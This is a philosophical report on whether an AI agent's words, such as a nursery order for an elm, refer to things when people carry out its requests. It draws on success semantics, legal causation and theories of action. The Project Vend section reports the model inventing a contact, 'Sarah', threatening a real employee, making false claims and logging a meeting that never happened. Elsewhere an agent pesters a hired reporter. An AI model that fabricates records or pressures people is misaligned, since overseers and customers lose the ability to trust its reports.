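# AI agents that act through other people, and what their words refer to

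## How does an AI agent bring things about through other people?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to work towards a goal by sending messages and using software tools. A language model learns from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which, and it writes by continuing whatever text it receives. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting its output to other software, so that a line of text from the model sends an email, searches a catalogue or buys a train ticket. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe a loop in which the model picks a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the outcome comes back to the model as more text before the model picks the next step. They treat the agent as part of a larger system, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model and H is the "harness", the software that gives the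 model its memory, tools and permissions. E is the environment in which the actions take effect, and U is the person or institution that sets the goal and gives the authority to pursue it.

Many things people want done require physical work that software can't do itself. If someone wants a tree in their garden or a full refrigerator, an agent without a robot body can only send a message, and whoever reads it does the rest. It is natural to say afterwards that the agent ordered a tree, but it is less clear whether its word "tree" referred to trees in the way a human customer's word would have.

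Philosophers discuss that question with two terms, reference and content. Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the thing it is about, as "Paris" refers to a city and "elm" to a kind of tree. Content is what a thought or message expresses, including what would make it true or satisfied. Two phrases can refer to the same thing but differ in content. "The tallest tree on Mill Road" and "the tree outside number 14" may refer to the same tree, but if another tree on the road grows taller, only the second phrase will still refer to the original one. Requests have content too. They are neither true nor false, but some outcomes satisfy them and others don't. Sending a hornbeam doesn't satisfy "please send an elm", even if nobody notices the difference.

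It is usually easy to explain why "elm" refers to elms when a person says it. She has seen some, or she picked up the word from people who had. A language model deals mainly with text, and sceptics argue that patterns among words only connect words with other words. Someone could learn from a dictionary in an unknown script which signs go with which and still have no idea which of them stands for a tree. One reply is that people who had seen elms wrote the text, and that real elms shaped its patterns. For example, "elm" turns up near "Dutch elm disease" because elms catch the disease. On this view, a long chain connects the model to real trees. Many recent models also learn from images, which weakens the sceptics' argument but doesn't settle the dispute, since a system might have processed thousands of photographs and still be unable to tell an elm from a hornbeam.

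An agent's words matter to this dispute in a way a chatbot's don't, because they have effects outside the conversation. If a program's use of "elm" regularly leads to elms in people's gardens, there is some connection between the word and the trees. But when a person plants the trees, the connection depends on someone who already understood the word. It is not obvious whether that person passes along the agent's reference or supplies one the agent never had.

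### An elm for 14 Mill Road

This report uses one invented example throughout. A householder asks an AI agent to have an elm sapling planted at 14 Mill Road. The agent orders one by writing to a nursery. A clerk reads the message and takes a particular sapling from the rows. A courier drives it to Mill Road and plants it. Later a neighbour writes to the agent that the elm is in.

Each of these people is an intermediary, meaning a person whose own action stands between the agent's message and the outcome, but they do different jobs. The clerk is a selector, an intermediary who decides which thing satisfies the agent's words. Until the clerk reaches for a sapling, nothing in the order has picked out any one tree. The courier is a carrier, who moves or handles something already picked out. The neighbour is a reporter, who tells the agent what happened. (The householder comes before the message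 and is not an intermediary in this sense, although the agent may well have taken the word "elm" straight from the householder's request.)

The jobs matter because they go wrong in different ways. If the clerk mistakes a hornbeam for an elm, the agent's word "elm" is applied to the wrong kind of tree. If the courier leaves the sapling at the wrong house, the word is still applied correctly, but the tree is in the wrong garden. If the neighbour confirms a planting that never took place, the confirmation changes only the agent's record, which is now false.

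One person may do several of these jobs. The owner of a small nursery might choose the sapling, drive it over, plant it and send the agent a photograph. The same person can also have different jobs for different words. The courier only carries the elm, but if two doors on the street are numbered 14, the courier decides which one "14 Mill Road" refers to, and so is a selector for the address.

An agent deleting a file, by contrast, can use a typed call, which is a command in a fixed format. Zhu and Cai point out that such a call names an operation and its arguments, and that the service receiving it can check the format, log the request and return the new state. If the command names file 4471, the number determines which file is deleted, though they add that a well-formed command can still be the wrong one. The nursery order has no such number. In their scheme the householder is U, and the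 clerk and courier would presumably fall under E, the environment, along with the van and the weather. That may be reasonable for an engineering diagram, but it leaves out the fact about the clerk that matters most here, that the clerk knows what "elm" means.

### A marketplace where software can hire people

The elm order is fiction, but similar requests exist. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) studies RentAHuman, a marketplace that launched in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people. An agent can connect to it through an API, which lets one program call another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools. It can then search for workers by skill, location and hourly rate, book them and follow the task. The platform holds the payment in escrow and releases it on completion. RentAHuman's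 home page asks whoever posts a task to state what needs doing, where, and what proof should come back. The poster then chooses a worker or lets an agent make the match, and reviews the proof before paying. The person who does the task normally also reports on it, so the agent's evidence that it was done comes from someone whose pay depends on that report.

By its own count, the platform had 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries within two weeks of its launch, and it has since claimed more than 787,000 profiles on its home page. A profile shows that someone signed up, but that person may never have worked. Mehta and Deshkumar found a similar problem with the number of tasks. The platform advertised 12,049 "bounties", as it calls its postings, on a day when they could find only 303. Those 303 postings offered a total of 12,049 places for workers, so the site was probably counting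 places.

The 303 postings, which covered about two weeks, were collected on 20 February 2026 by querying a public address on the platform that returns every visible posting without a login. Each record has an identifier whose first characters depend on how the poster logged in. The platform's server assigns those characters, so posters can't choose them. Judging by these characters, 204 postings came from people (or programs) using the website, 52 came through the API and 47 through MCP, so 99 postings (32.7%) came through software channels.

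The 99 postings that came through software may not all be the work of AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar note that a person can post through the API, and that a program can operate a web browser and pass for a person. They call 32.7% a lower bound on automated posting, but the share posted by AI agents could be higher or lower. The timing of the posts does suggest some sort of automation. The median gap between posts was 240 seconds in the software channels and 2,021 seconds on the website, and one MCP account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. A simple script could do that too. Workers had almost no information about what kind of poster they were dealing with, because the field for poster type read "human" in 300 of the 303 records, including all 99 that came through software. Somebody who answers such a posting may interpret it on the assumption that a person wrote it.

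Only 14 of the 303 postings required a worker to be in a particular place, so errands like the elm were rare in this sample. One of these, from an account with the display name "Clawdia", was for a delivery in Barcelona and specified the item, the recipient, the place and the time. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, reproduces a harmless posting that fits this description. It is a request, written as if by an agent on behalf of "my human David", for someone to meet David at the door of Soho House in Barcelona at 19:30 on 13 February 2026 "with a cold Pepsi in hand". Any cold Pepsi would do, but the worker would have had to find one particular David, with only the place and time to recognise him by. Krook also remarks that an agent can use hired people's senses. For example, it can ask a worker whether some food smells bad before the delivery goes ahead, and it then has to rely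 on the worker's report because it has no means of checking the smell itself.

*A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, an article in The Decoder, lists tasks that leave very different amounts of choice to the worker. One was to pick up a registered package from a post office. Registration singles out one package, so the worker would only have had to carry it. Another paid $5 for photographs of things that an AI would find "fascinating or confusing", and left the choice of object entirely to the photographer. The words of that request may not refer to any particular thing, and it is hard to see how they could before the photographer has chosen one.

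Much of this activity may not be serious. The Decoder's writer thought the platform was probably a gimmick. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered his services at $5 an hour and heard from no agents. He then applied for tasks himself. An agent named Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and sent him ten messages within 24 hours when he hesitated. After two days he had earned nothing. The marketplace is therefore decent evidence that software can send requests to strangers, but rather poor evidence that strangers often carry them out.

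Zhu and Cai's critical review, which covers work up to 31 August 2026, found parts of a system for handing work from agents to people, but no general protocol for recruiting, paying, prioritising and verifying human work across institutions. They reviewed only selected work, so such a protocol may exist elsewhere. Among the parts they found, MCP lets a server ask the user for structured input in the middle of a task, and Agent2Agent, a protocol for exchanges between agents, lets a task wait until someone provides further information. They think "escalation" describes present practice better than full delegation, since an agent turns to a person for an approval, a missing fact or a physical action that it can't perform. Without a common format to fix what "elm" or "David" refers to, an agent's request usually goes out in ordinary language, and the reader has to work out whatever the wording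 leaves open.

### A shop with people behind it

Anthropic's *Project Vend* is better evidence of people doing what a model asked, over weeks and with real goods. It describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It was told that people at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, could restock or inspect the shop for an hourly fee. Andon Labs employees came by from time to time to fill the shelves. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, wrote to the model on Slack to ask for products or mention delays. In the terms of the elm example, the restockers were carriers, and anyone who inspected the shop or complained about a late order was a reporter.

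Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, and nobody told the model. The model's email tool could not send real emails, so its messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which also stocked the shelves. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, metal cubes became popular, and the shop took its steepest loss by buying many of them and selling them below cost. Although the model was wrong about who received its orders, when it ordered "tungsten cubes", tungsten cubes still arrived at the office.

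At other times the people and things the model referred to did not exist. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up on Venmo, a payment service. Then, on the afternoon of 31 March 2025, it referred to a conversation about restocking plans with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the model's replies turned hostile and it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". During the same exchanges, which ran overnight, it claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it said it would deliver products to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's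 security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security that had not happened, and after that it went back to normal. Anthropic says it doesn't know what set off the episode, though it concedes that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive (the model had been told it was using email when it was using Slack).

The problem with "Sarah" came to light through the intermediary. The name looked like any other in the model's messages, and it took someone who knew the staff of Andon Labs to notice that it referred to no one.

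When Anthropic continued the experiment with newer models and opened shops in New York and London, the model still relied on people. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), staff still delivered the items and stacked the shelves, and the company withheld a payment interface so that the model had to check with a human before it bought anything. The sequel also includes a near opposite of the Sarah case. An employee claimed to have seen several people take things from the fridge without paying, and the model proposed to message the thieves and demand the money. If the claim was true, "the thieves" referred to real people, but nobody had identified them and the model had no way to reach them.

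According to Fortune (2026), Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, Andon Market, has since hired two full-time workers, though Andon Labs is their legal employer. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company's explanation that the shop has human staff "because Luna knew that she needed them". That is a generous description of a program, and whether it is more than a figure of speech depends on questions like the ones at issue here. Willison (2026) reports, from Andon Labs' own account, that the agent at the company's Stockholm café ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The staff told it that they couldn't cook them, and when it suggested the high-speed oven, they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

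The order for eggs succeeded in getting eggs but failed as café management. Any theory that explains reference by success has to say which kind of success counts. In this case, as with the elm, the agent acted through people who knew what the word meant. There are two main candidates for what makes the agent's word refer to what it does. On success semantics, the agent's word "elm" is about elms if elms are what make the actions that rely on the word succeed. On the deference account, the word is about elms because the agent uses it as the clerk and other competent speakers do, and leaves it to them to settle what it applies to.

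## How does success semantics decide what a thought is about?

Success semantics goes back to Frank Ramsey's part of *Facts and Propositions*, a symposium by Ramsey and Moore (1927). Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, wanted to know what connects a judgment with the things it is about. He considered a chicken that has learned from unpleasant experiences to avoid a certain kind of caterpillar. Ramsey thought one could say that the chicken believes the caterpillars to be poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. The chicken has no word for poison and perhaps no idea of it. Its behaviour is connected with poison because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous and useless if they aren't. More generally, if some condition p is necessary and sufficient for certain actions to be useful, those actions amount to a belief that p.

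According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, this was the paper in which his work on mind and language took on what he called a "pragmatist tendency". For Ramsey, someone who says it is true that Caesar was murdered is only saying that Caesar was murdered, so he did not define truth as usefulness. Usefulness determines a belief's content, and whether that content is true depends on the world.

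### One belief and one desire

Ramsey's chicken does only one thing with its belief, but people act on a single belief in many ways, depending on what they want. The philosopher Jamie Whyte built this into the theory in 1990, with a formula that Nanay quotes in *Success semantics* (2012). Put plainly, a belief is true in whatever condition would guarantee that the believer gets what she wants by acting on it, whichever desire it combines with to make her act.

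Suppose Ann has a belief about a cupboard, and we don't yet know its content. She wants to eat a cookie, and the belief and the desire together cause her to open the cupboard and reach inside. This gets her a cookie if there are cookies in the cupboard, so she may believe that there are. We can test this by changing the desire. If she wanted to keep the cookies from the dog, the same belief would cause her to shut the cupboard door. If she wanted to give one to a neighbour, it would cause her to take a plate to the cupboard. All of these actions need the cookies to be in the cupboard in order to succeed. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, stress that a belief's truth condition is this constant factor, which secures success whatever the goal, for actions the person would take as well as those she does take. A false belief that happens to lead to success once is therefore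 not a counterexample.

Dokic and Engel also restrict the principle to full beliefs. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not may stay at home to avoid a wet picnic. This succeeds whether or not it rains, so we can't infer anything about rain from its success.

The formula assumes that Ann's desires already have content. Whyte addressed this in a later paper, which Chandler's *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (2006) breaks into three steps. First, a simple desire is for whatever makes it go away and makes the person more likely to do the same thing next time. Someone who wants chocolate goes to the fridge, eats some, stops wanting it, and is more likely to try the fridge again. Second, the formula gives content to the beliefs that combine with these simple desires. Third, those beliefs give content to the remaining desires, including the desire to be cremated, which can't reinforce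 any behaviour because the person is dead when it is fulfilled. Chandler objects that the second step needs more than the first supplies, because the formula covers every desire that a belief might combine with. If a belief also combines with more complicated desires, its content depends on desires the theory hasn't yet explained.

In *Success Semantics*, a thesis defending Whyte, Shojaeenejad (2017) raises a different worry about the first step. Fake chocolate with the right taste and crunch would remove the desire for chocolate and reinforce the behaviour just as well as real chocolate. Shojaeenejad therefore starts with desires for experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste, which the fake does satisfy, and builds up to more complicated beliefs and desires.

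A similar starting point is hard to find for the agent that orders an elm. The householder gives the agent its goal as a sentence, and what would satisfy that sentence depends on what "elm" refers to, which the theory was supposed to explain. Developers do often train language models by reinforcement, but a scorer who mistakes a hornbeam for an elm will give both the same score. One could say instead that the agent succeeds when the householder gets what she asked for. Success semantics can then explain something about the agent's words, but only by relying on a person's desire whose content is already fixed.

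### Separating a belief from its companions

Ann needs more than one true belief to get her cookie. If she rightly believes that the cookies are in the cupboard but wrongly believes that the cupboard is in the cellar, she will come back with nothing. As the philosopher Simon Blackburn put it, there may be "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head" that could misdirect what she does.

The usual answer is to compare many actions. Nanay presents it as a set of simultaneous equations, where each B is a belief:

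- Action 1 succeeds if B1, B2 and B3 are true.
- Action 2 succeeds if B1, B4 and B5 are true.
- Action 3 succeeds if B1, B6 and B7 are true.

B1 appears in every line, so its content is the condition that every line requires once we remove what the other beliefs contribute. The same goes for B2, which will appear in other lines with other beliefs. Suppose Ann wants to eat a fresh cookie and also wants to keep the cookies from the dog. Only the first plan requires the cookies to be fresh, and only the second requires that the dog can't open the door. Both plans require the cookies to be in the cupboard.

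Comparison also deals with lucky successes. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) describes someone who believes the four o'clock train leaves at five but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. His two mistakes cancel out. But other actions based on the same belief would fail, such as telling a friend with an accurate watch when to come.

### The locked cupboard

Ann's action can fail even if all her beliefs are true. The cookies may be in the cupboard, and she may know the way to the kitchen, but she will fail if somebody has locked the door without her knowledge. The American philosopher Robert Brandom raised this problem against Whyte in 1994, remarking that ignorance is "no less a threat than error". If Whyte's formula requires a condition that guarantees success, then it doesn't give "there are cookies in the cupboard" as the content of Ann's belief. The condition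 also has to include an unlocked door, a floor that will hold her, and no burglar who gets there first. John Perry, whom Dokic and Engel quote, extended the point to gravity. A person who reaches for a glass of water on the moon may end up with the water all over his face, but it would be strange to say that on earth he succeeds because he believes something about gravitational forces.

Whyte replied that when Ann sets off for the cupboard, she does believe that there is no physical impediment to her getting a cookie. The locked door makes this belief false, so the failure again comes from a false belief. Nanay argues that these "no-impediment beliefs" don't solve the problem, whichever of two ways Whyte defines them.

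If no-impediment beliefs are the beliefs a person needs in order to be motivated to act, their truth doesn't guarantee success. Ann wouldn't bother with the cupboard if she thought it was locked, but she can try it without believing that it's unlocked, because she may never have thought about locks at all. People also act when they think they have only a chance of succeeding, and that belief can be true even if they fail. If no-impediment beliefs are instead whatever beliefs would, if true and added to the others, guarantee success, then the guarantee holds by definition, whatever the other beliefs are about. Brandom had made much the same complaint.

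González de Prado Salas thinks the charge of triviality is too hasty. Even if each statement of the form "if all these beliefs are true, the action will succeed" is trivial on its own, comparing several of them may still show what one belief contributes. I think he is right, and that the difficulty now lies in making the comparison.

Dokic and Engel try to defend the principle without assuming that people hold many beliefs about things like locks and gravity. Someone who looks out of the window and sees that it is raining is in a position to know that her eyes are working, though she hasn't thought about her eyes. In the same way, they argue, someone who picks up a glass is in a position to know that nobody has glued it to the table. She didn't need to know this beforehand, because the knowledge comes from the action. Dokic and Engel call such beliefs implicit, meaning that if she were to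 form one, her experience of acting would justify it.

González de Prado Salas replies that this works only when the action succeeds. If the glass is glued down, an agent's experience of tugging at it gives her no reason to believe that it is free. So she has no implicit false belief that could explain her failure, and such failures were the original problem. Dokic and Engel think that mere attempts and successful actions are different kinds of thing, and they could restrict their principle to successful actions. But then it couldn't show that true beliefs guarantee success.

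González de Prado Salas has a more general objection, which grants that people somehow represent the absence of every obstacle. Take the belief that the water in a pot is boiling. If it is true, one can cook pasta in the water, unless the pasta is rotten. Comparing this with another action, using the water to set a thermometer to 100°C, removes the condition about the pasta, because rotten pasta makes no difference to the thermometer. The comparison also removes the condition that the water not be too salty, because salt raises the boiling point and so spoils the thermometer setting, but salty water is fine for pasta. But the comparison does not remove obstacles to both actions, such as very low air pressure, which would make the water boil at a much lower temperature, or somebody knocking the pot over a second later.

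Written as a formula, the condition for the success of action number i is

Sᵢ = P ∧ Cᵢ ∧ N,

where ∧ means "and". P is what the belief says, Cᵢ is whatever only some of the actions need, and N is whatever all of them need. Comparing actions removes each Cᵢ, but it leaves P ∧ N. One can always look for a further action that doesn't need some part of N, but there is no guarantee that the person would ever do it. Young children and animals act on a given belief in only a few ways. Even adults have limits: an eleventh-century carpenter had beliefs about chairs but would hardly have had plans for a chair without gravity. If the theory adds actions that the person isn't disposed to perform, it needs a rule for which ones to add, and different rules will give the belief different contents.

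### Counting only the successes

Blackburn gives up the guarantee, accepting that true beliefs sometimes lead to failure, and asks only what explains the successes. He also starts from the parts of a representation instead of whole beliefs, partly because many sentences are hardly ever used, while the words in them are used constantly. His rule, the Fundamental Schema, is that a term refers to a thing if and only if, when actual or possible actions based on representations containing the term succeed, they typically do so "at least partly because of something about" that thing. A locked door no longer matters, because it causes a failure and the rule considers only successes.

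The schema suits the agent's order well. When requests containing the word "elm" get people what they wanted, the explanation usually involves elms, for example that the nursery had one in stock or that elms stand up well to wind. The rule doesn't require every request to work, and it assigns reference directly to a word.

González de Prado Salas thinks that the problem of obstacles remains. A bird's success in catching insects depends on the insects, but also on the state of the air. People usually wouldn't mention the air when explaining that success, but someone who studies flight would, and might leave out the insect's path, which the bird surely does represent. What belongs in an explanation varies with the interests of whoever is asking, and it would be odd if what the bird represents varied with them too. Blackburn suggests using contrast to exclude things like oxygen and gravity,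 since they are background to success of every kind. According to González de Prado Salas, that fails when all the actions based on one representation depend on a condition that few other actions depend on. For example, the same bird might need certain weather to catch insects but not to catch worms under water. He adds that "typically" can't just mean "most often", and that it is hard to say what else it means without relying on the content that the schema is supposed to explain. He doesn't claim that these arguments refute Blackburn.

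Suppose an agent uses the word "elm" only to order saplings for people who want a healthy tree. Each success depends partly on facts about elms and partly on the nursery being free of the fungus that causes Dutch elm disease. Comparing these orders with orders for hornbeams doesn't rule out the fungus, because hornbeam orders don't depend on it. Taken literally, the schema implies that "elm" refers to the fungus as well as the tree. But if the agent also asks someone to cut down a dead elm, that request can succeed even with the fungus all over the trunk. Using a word for many different purposes therefore leaves fewer rivals to its proper referent. This is encouraging for agents built on language models, since people give them very varied tasks. It doesn't prove that every rival will be ruled out, and rivals may well remain for a rare word that an agent has used for only one purpose.

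### What guides the hand

Nanay gives up the guarantee in another way, and he applies the theory only to "pragmatic representations", the mental states that immediately cause and guide an action. To eat an apple, one has to represent roughly where it is, how big it is and how heavy, or the hand will go to the wrong place or close too far. Nanay argues that these states aren't beliefs. His evidence is an exhibit in science museums, where people throw a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything they see to the left. They miss at first, but learn to hit the basket with practice. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn. He says that during the relearning, what they believe and see about the basket's position stays the same, while whatever guides their arms changes.

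A correct representation of this kind raises the probability of success but doesn't guarantee it, since the apple may explode, for example. Nanay requires it to raise the probability whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. Ann's belief about the cookies fails that test, because it raises the probability only if she also has suitable other beliefs. A representation that guides grasping an apple passes the test for grasping and for reaching, which is part of grasping. It fails for lifting, because a person could grasp an apple correctly and have the wrong idea of how to lift it. Nanay therefore takes the largest action that passes the test, here the grasp, and identifies the content of the representation with the condition that makes this action more likely to succeed.

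González de Prado Salas tests Nanay's rule on a frog that shoots its tongue at a fly. The frog represents the fly as being at a certain point. But if the frog is in the northern hemisphere, the shot is also more likely to succeed if the fly is in the northern hemisphere than if it is in the southern. And because the tongue might swerve, the shot is more likely to succeed if the fly is slightly to the right of that point than if it is elsewhere in the universe. Nanay's rule gives no reason to choose one of these conditions over another. Choosing the condition that raises the probability most doesn't help, since "the fly is at that point and no falling leaf is in the way" raises it further, and the content would then again include the absence of obstacles. The same problem seems to affect Shojaeenejad's account, which applies Nanay's idea of raising the probability to whole sets of beliefs.

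### Beliefs in words

Nanay presents his narrow theory as a return to Ramsey, who, he says, explicitly claimed that the approach should not be extended to beliefs expressed in words. Ramsey actually says less than that. He says the pragmatist view might well be correct for the chicken's sort of belief, then sets that sort aside to discuss beliefs "expressed in words, or possibly images or other symbols", which he thinks are a more proper subject for logic. He doesn't argue that the chicken account would fail for them. A few pages later he even says that the importance of beliefs lies in their causes and "more especially their effects", and asks what reason anyone has to want to believe a sentence when it is true, other than that the effects are more often satisfactory.

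In the exact language he imagines, each name means an object, but he declines to analyse this relation further. He says that doing so would help a logician no more than studying the atoms in chessmen would help someone understand chess.

This matters for an AI agent because its plans are usually text. Before it writes to the nursery, the agent may produce a line such as "order an elm sapling for 14 Mill Road". If the chicken account applies only to wordless behaviour, it can't explain what "elm" refers to in that line. Ramsey's remarks on sentences don't explain it either, since he set aside the relation between a name and its object. Nanay says his version leaves the content of other mental states to some other theory. The versions that could apply are Whyte's and Dokic and Engel's, which cover beliefs in general, and Blackburn's, which is the easiest to apply because it deals with individual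 terms.

The line about the sapling is a cause of what happens next, because the model reads it back before choosing its next step and the software sends the message as written. That makes the word in the text a fair candidate for a vehicle in Blackburn's sense, even though some pattern in the model's internal calculations may also correspond to the chicken's belief.

### From the action to the outcome

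When Ann reaches into the cupboard, her action succeeds or fails within arm's reach. The agent sends a message, and three people then act before anyone can report that the elm is in. Does any version of success semantics rule out success that depends on other people's actions in this way?

None of the three versions of success semantics requires an action to succeed by a particular kind of causal route. Ramsey requires only that the actions be useful if and only if p. Whyte's formula requires the belief and the desire to cause the action, and the action to fulfil the desire, but it doesn't specify by what means. Blackburn's "because" applies to the success itself, which must depend "at least partly" on something about the thing referred to, so other things can contribute too, such as a courier turning up.

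This omission shouldn't count for too much. The examples in these texts are mostly of a person reaching for something or an animal catching food, and the writers may not have thought about orders and errands. Dokic and Engel do say that success is never the agent's work alone, because her contribution and "that of Mother Nature" are too intertwined to tell apart. But they mean things like gravity and glasses not being glued down, and their argument doesn't show whether a clerk's free choice can be treated the same way.

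Dokic and Engel's version does add a requirement about knowledge. Someone who lifts a glass can tell from lifting it that it was free. The agent doesn't experience the planting and learns of it from the neighbour's message. Their version allows knowledge gained by inference, so the message could be enough if the neighbour is reliable.

Nanay's version comes closest to limiting the route. By his rule, the content of the state that guides a grasp concerns the grasp, not what the person then does with the apple. It also leaves out which particular thing is involved. He imagines that Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, who is the film star Cary Grant. The state that guides her hand represents the position and angle of a face, and would be the same whichever name she knew him by. If an agent had anything like a pragmatic representation, it would presumably guide the sending of the message and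 represent little more than the nursery's address. It would not cover the planting, since a false belief might lead the agent to cancel the order before then. Yet even this limit comes from the agent's own mind. Nanay's test is whether a correct representation helps no matter what else is in the agent's head. It doesn't consider what is in other people's heads, so a clerk who can't tell an elm from a hornbeam counts the same as the apple that explodes.

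## Does another person's free choice break the link between the agent and the outcome?

Success semantics treats a clerk's mistake and an exploding apple alike, but the law distinguishes what people choose to do from what merely happens. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré asked which of the many conditions behind a harm count as its causes. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton 1992) repeats one of their examples. A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. The flames are about to go out when B, who isn't working with A, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. The forest would not have burned without A's cigarette, but Hart and Honoré hold that B caused the fire and A did not. They think we generally stop tracing an outcome back when we reach a person's voluntary act that was intended to bring it about.

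Hart and Honoré start from the simplest cases of responsibility, such as pushing, breaking or bending something, where we say that a person did it. In a passage quoted at length in Steward's *Causing Things and Doing Things* (2014), they treat causing a fire through carelessness as a longer-range version of these cases, because only normal conditions lie between the act and the damage. When another person steps in, they no longer see the outcome as an extension of what the first person did. Honoré gave a further reason in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005). If we never stopped at other people's choices, we would have to share our achievements with everyone who made them possible. A student's exam success would belong equally to her parents, teachers, doctor and whoever gave her a grant.

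In the elm case, this seems to end the agent's part early. The clerk deliberately took a sapling from the row, the courier deliberately planted it, and nobody forced either of them. A sceptic can argue that whatever followed the clerk's choice was the clerk's and the courier's doing. On that view, the planting isn't the agent's success, and it can't help explain what the agent's word "elm" refers to.

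Hart and Honoré's rule has exceptions, though, and the elm order looks like one of them. The clerk sends an elm because the message asked for one, whereas B was not acting in concert with A. In Lipton's version of the rule, an earlier act no longer counts as a cause when a later voluntary act exploits the situation it created, unless people commonly exploit such situations. For example, someone who leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York is still a cause of its loss, although the thief chose to take it. If the owner's carelessness still counts as a cause there, the clerk's decision to fill the order is hardly a reason to stop counting the order as one.

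Honoré's entry also covers responsibility for influencing other people. He thinks we would naturally say that someone who coerces or deceives a person causes that person's act, but he calls the weaker influence of advice or encouragement only analogous to causing. An order to a nursery presumably falls somewhere in between, since nobody coerces the clerk but filling orders is the clerk's job.

The rule is about responsibility, whatever its exceptions. It applies only when the outcome depended on the earlier act, since otherwise there would be nothing to cancel, and Honoré explains that the "breaks" are not physical gaps in the course of events. The forest fire still depended on A's cigarette. Some legal theorists think that whether the outcome depended on the act is the only causal question, and that the rest is a decision about who should bear the loss. Dependence is also what matters for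 success semantics. Facts about elms can help to explain a success, as Blackburn's Fundamental Schema requires, whether the agent, the clerk or nobody gets credit for the planting.

Lipton also doubts that the rule matches our ordinary judgments about causes. In another of Hart and Honoré's examples, someone carelessly leaves a lift shaft open, and a boy pretending to be the lift operator invites a visitor to step in. On their account, the boy's trick means the open shaft didn't cause the visitor's injuries. Lipton thinks we would blame the boy but might still call the open shaft a cause, because what matters is whether something made the effect more likely.

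He contrasts this with a driver who speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at a junction. Without the speeding, the driver would have reached the junction at a different moment, but the speeding did not make a collision more likely. An agent's email could be connected to an elm in the same accidental way. Suppose a clerk stops to answer the agent's question about opening hours, misses the bus, and on the next one sits beside someone who decides to buy an elm. The order for 14 Mill Road, by contrast, made an elm at that address far more likely.

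### Whose doing it was, and what the words were about

The sceptic's argument confuses whose doing an outcome was with whether anyone referred to it. Suppose a reader writes to the local paper that the mayor should resign, and the mayor reads the letter and resigns. The resignation is the mayor's own act, but "the mayor" in the letter referred to the mayor all along. Conversely, someone who breaks a vase by backing into it unawares has not referred to it in word or thought.

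We also ordinarily describe people's actions in ways that include effects that depend on other people's choices. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called our ability to describe an act narrowly or extend the description to include its effects the "accordion effect". In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson held that the man performs one act, which we can describe in four ways. What the prowler does next is the prowler's own act, but it is still true that the man alerted him.

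By the same reasoning, sending the message, ordering an elm and having an elm planted at 14 Mill Road can be one act under three descriptions. It would be false to say that the agent planted an elm, but "having an elm planted" allows for other people doing the work. Feinberg also argued, against Hart and Honoré, that the more predictable someone's voluntary response is, the less reason there is to think that it breaks the causal connection. Few voluntary responses are more predictable than a clerk filling an order.

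Davidson thought the accordion effect applied only to agents. If Jones swings a bat and the ball breaks a window, we say that Jones broke the window but not that the bat did, although the bat's movement caused the breakage. Anyone who doubts that an AI agent performs actions can therefore refuse to say that it had an elm planted. Whether the elm was planted would still depend on the agent's message, as the breakage depended on the bat's movement. Success semantics grew out of an example about a chicken's belief, so it may not require the agent to meet every condition for human action.

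### A second person inside the action

A subtler worry comes from the causal theory of action. On this theory, a movement is an intentional action if the person's own reasons or intentions cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the man on his rope and is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. His desire causes the movement, but he doesn't drop the man on purpose.

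One proposed remedy is to require that the behaviour be sensitive to the intention. As the philosopher John Bishop put it in 1989, if the intention had been different, the behaviour would have been correspondingly different. The climber's slipping hands don't meet this condition, because his nerves would have loosened his grip in the same way even if he had intended to let go slowly or with one hand.

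Ten years earlier Christopher Peacocke had described a case that meets the condition. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from her brain, decides to carry it out, and stimulates her nerves so that her body moves exactly as she intended. With a different intention she would have moved differently. Yet the movement doesn't seem to be her action, because it was up to the neurophysiologist whether and how her body moved. Peacocke concluded that the chain from intention to behaviour should not run through another person's intentions. If this restriction applied to the elm order, nothing after the clerk's decision could be the agent's doing.

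Bishop answered with a different patient. Some of her nerves no longer connect, and an assistant holds together the wires that bridge the gap. Whenever the patient raises her arm, the causal chain runs through the assistant's intentional action, but it is hard to deny that she raises it herself. Jesús Aguilar adds in *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* that Peacocke's ban on such chains is arbitrary for a causal theory. Such a theory accepts nerves and wires as links, so it should explain why another person's action cannot be one.

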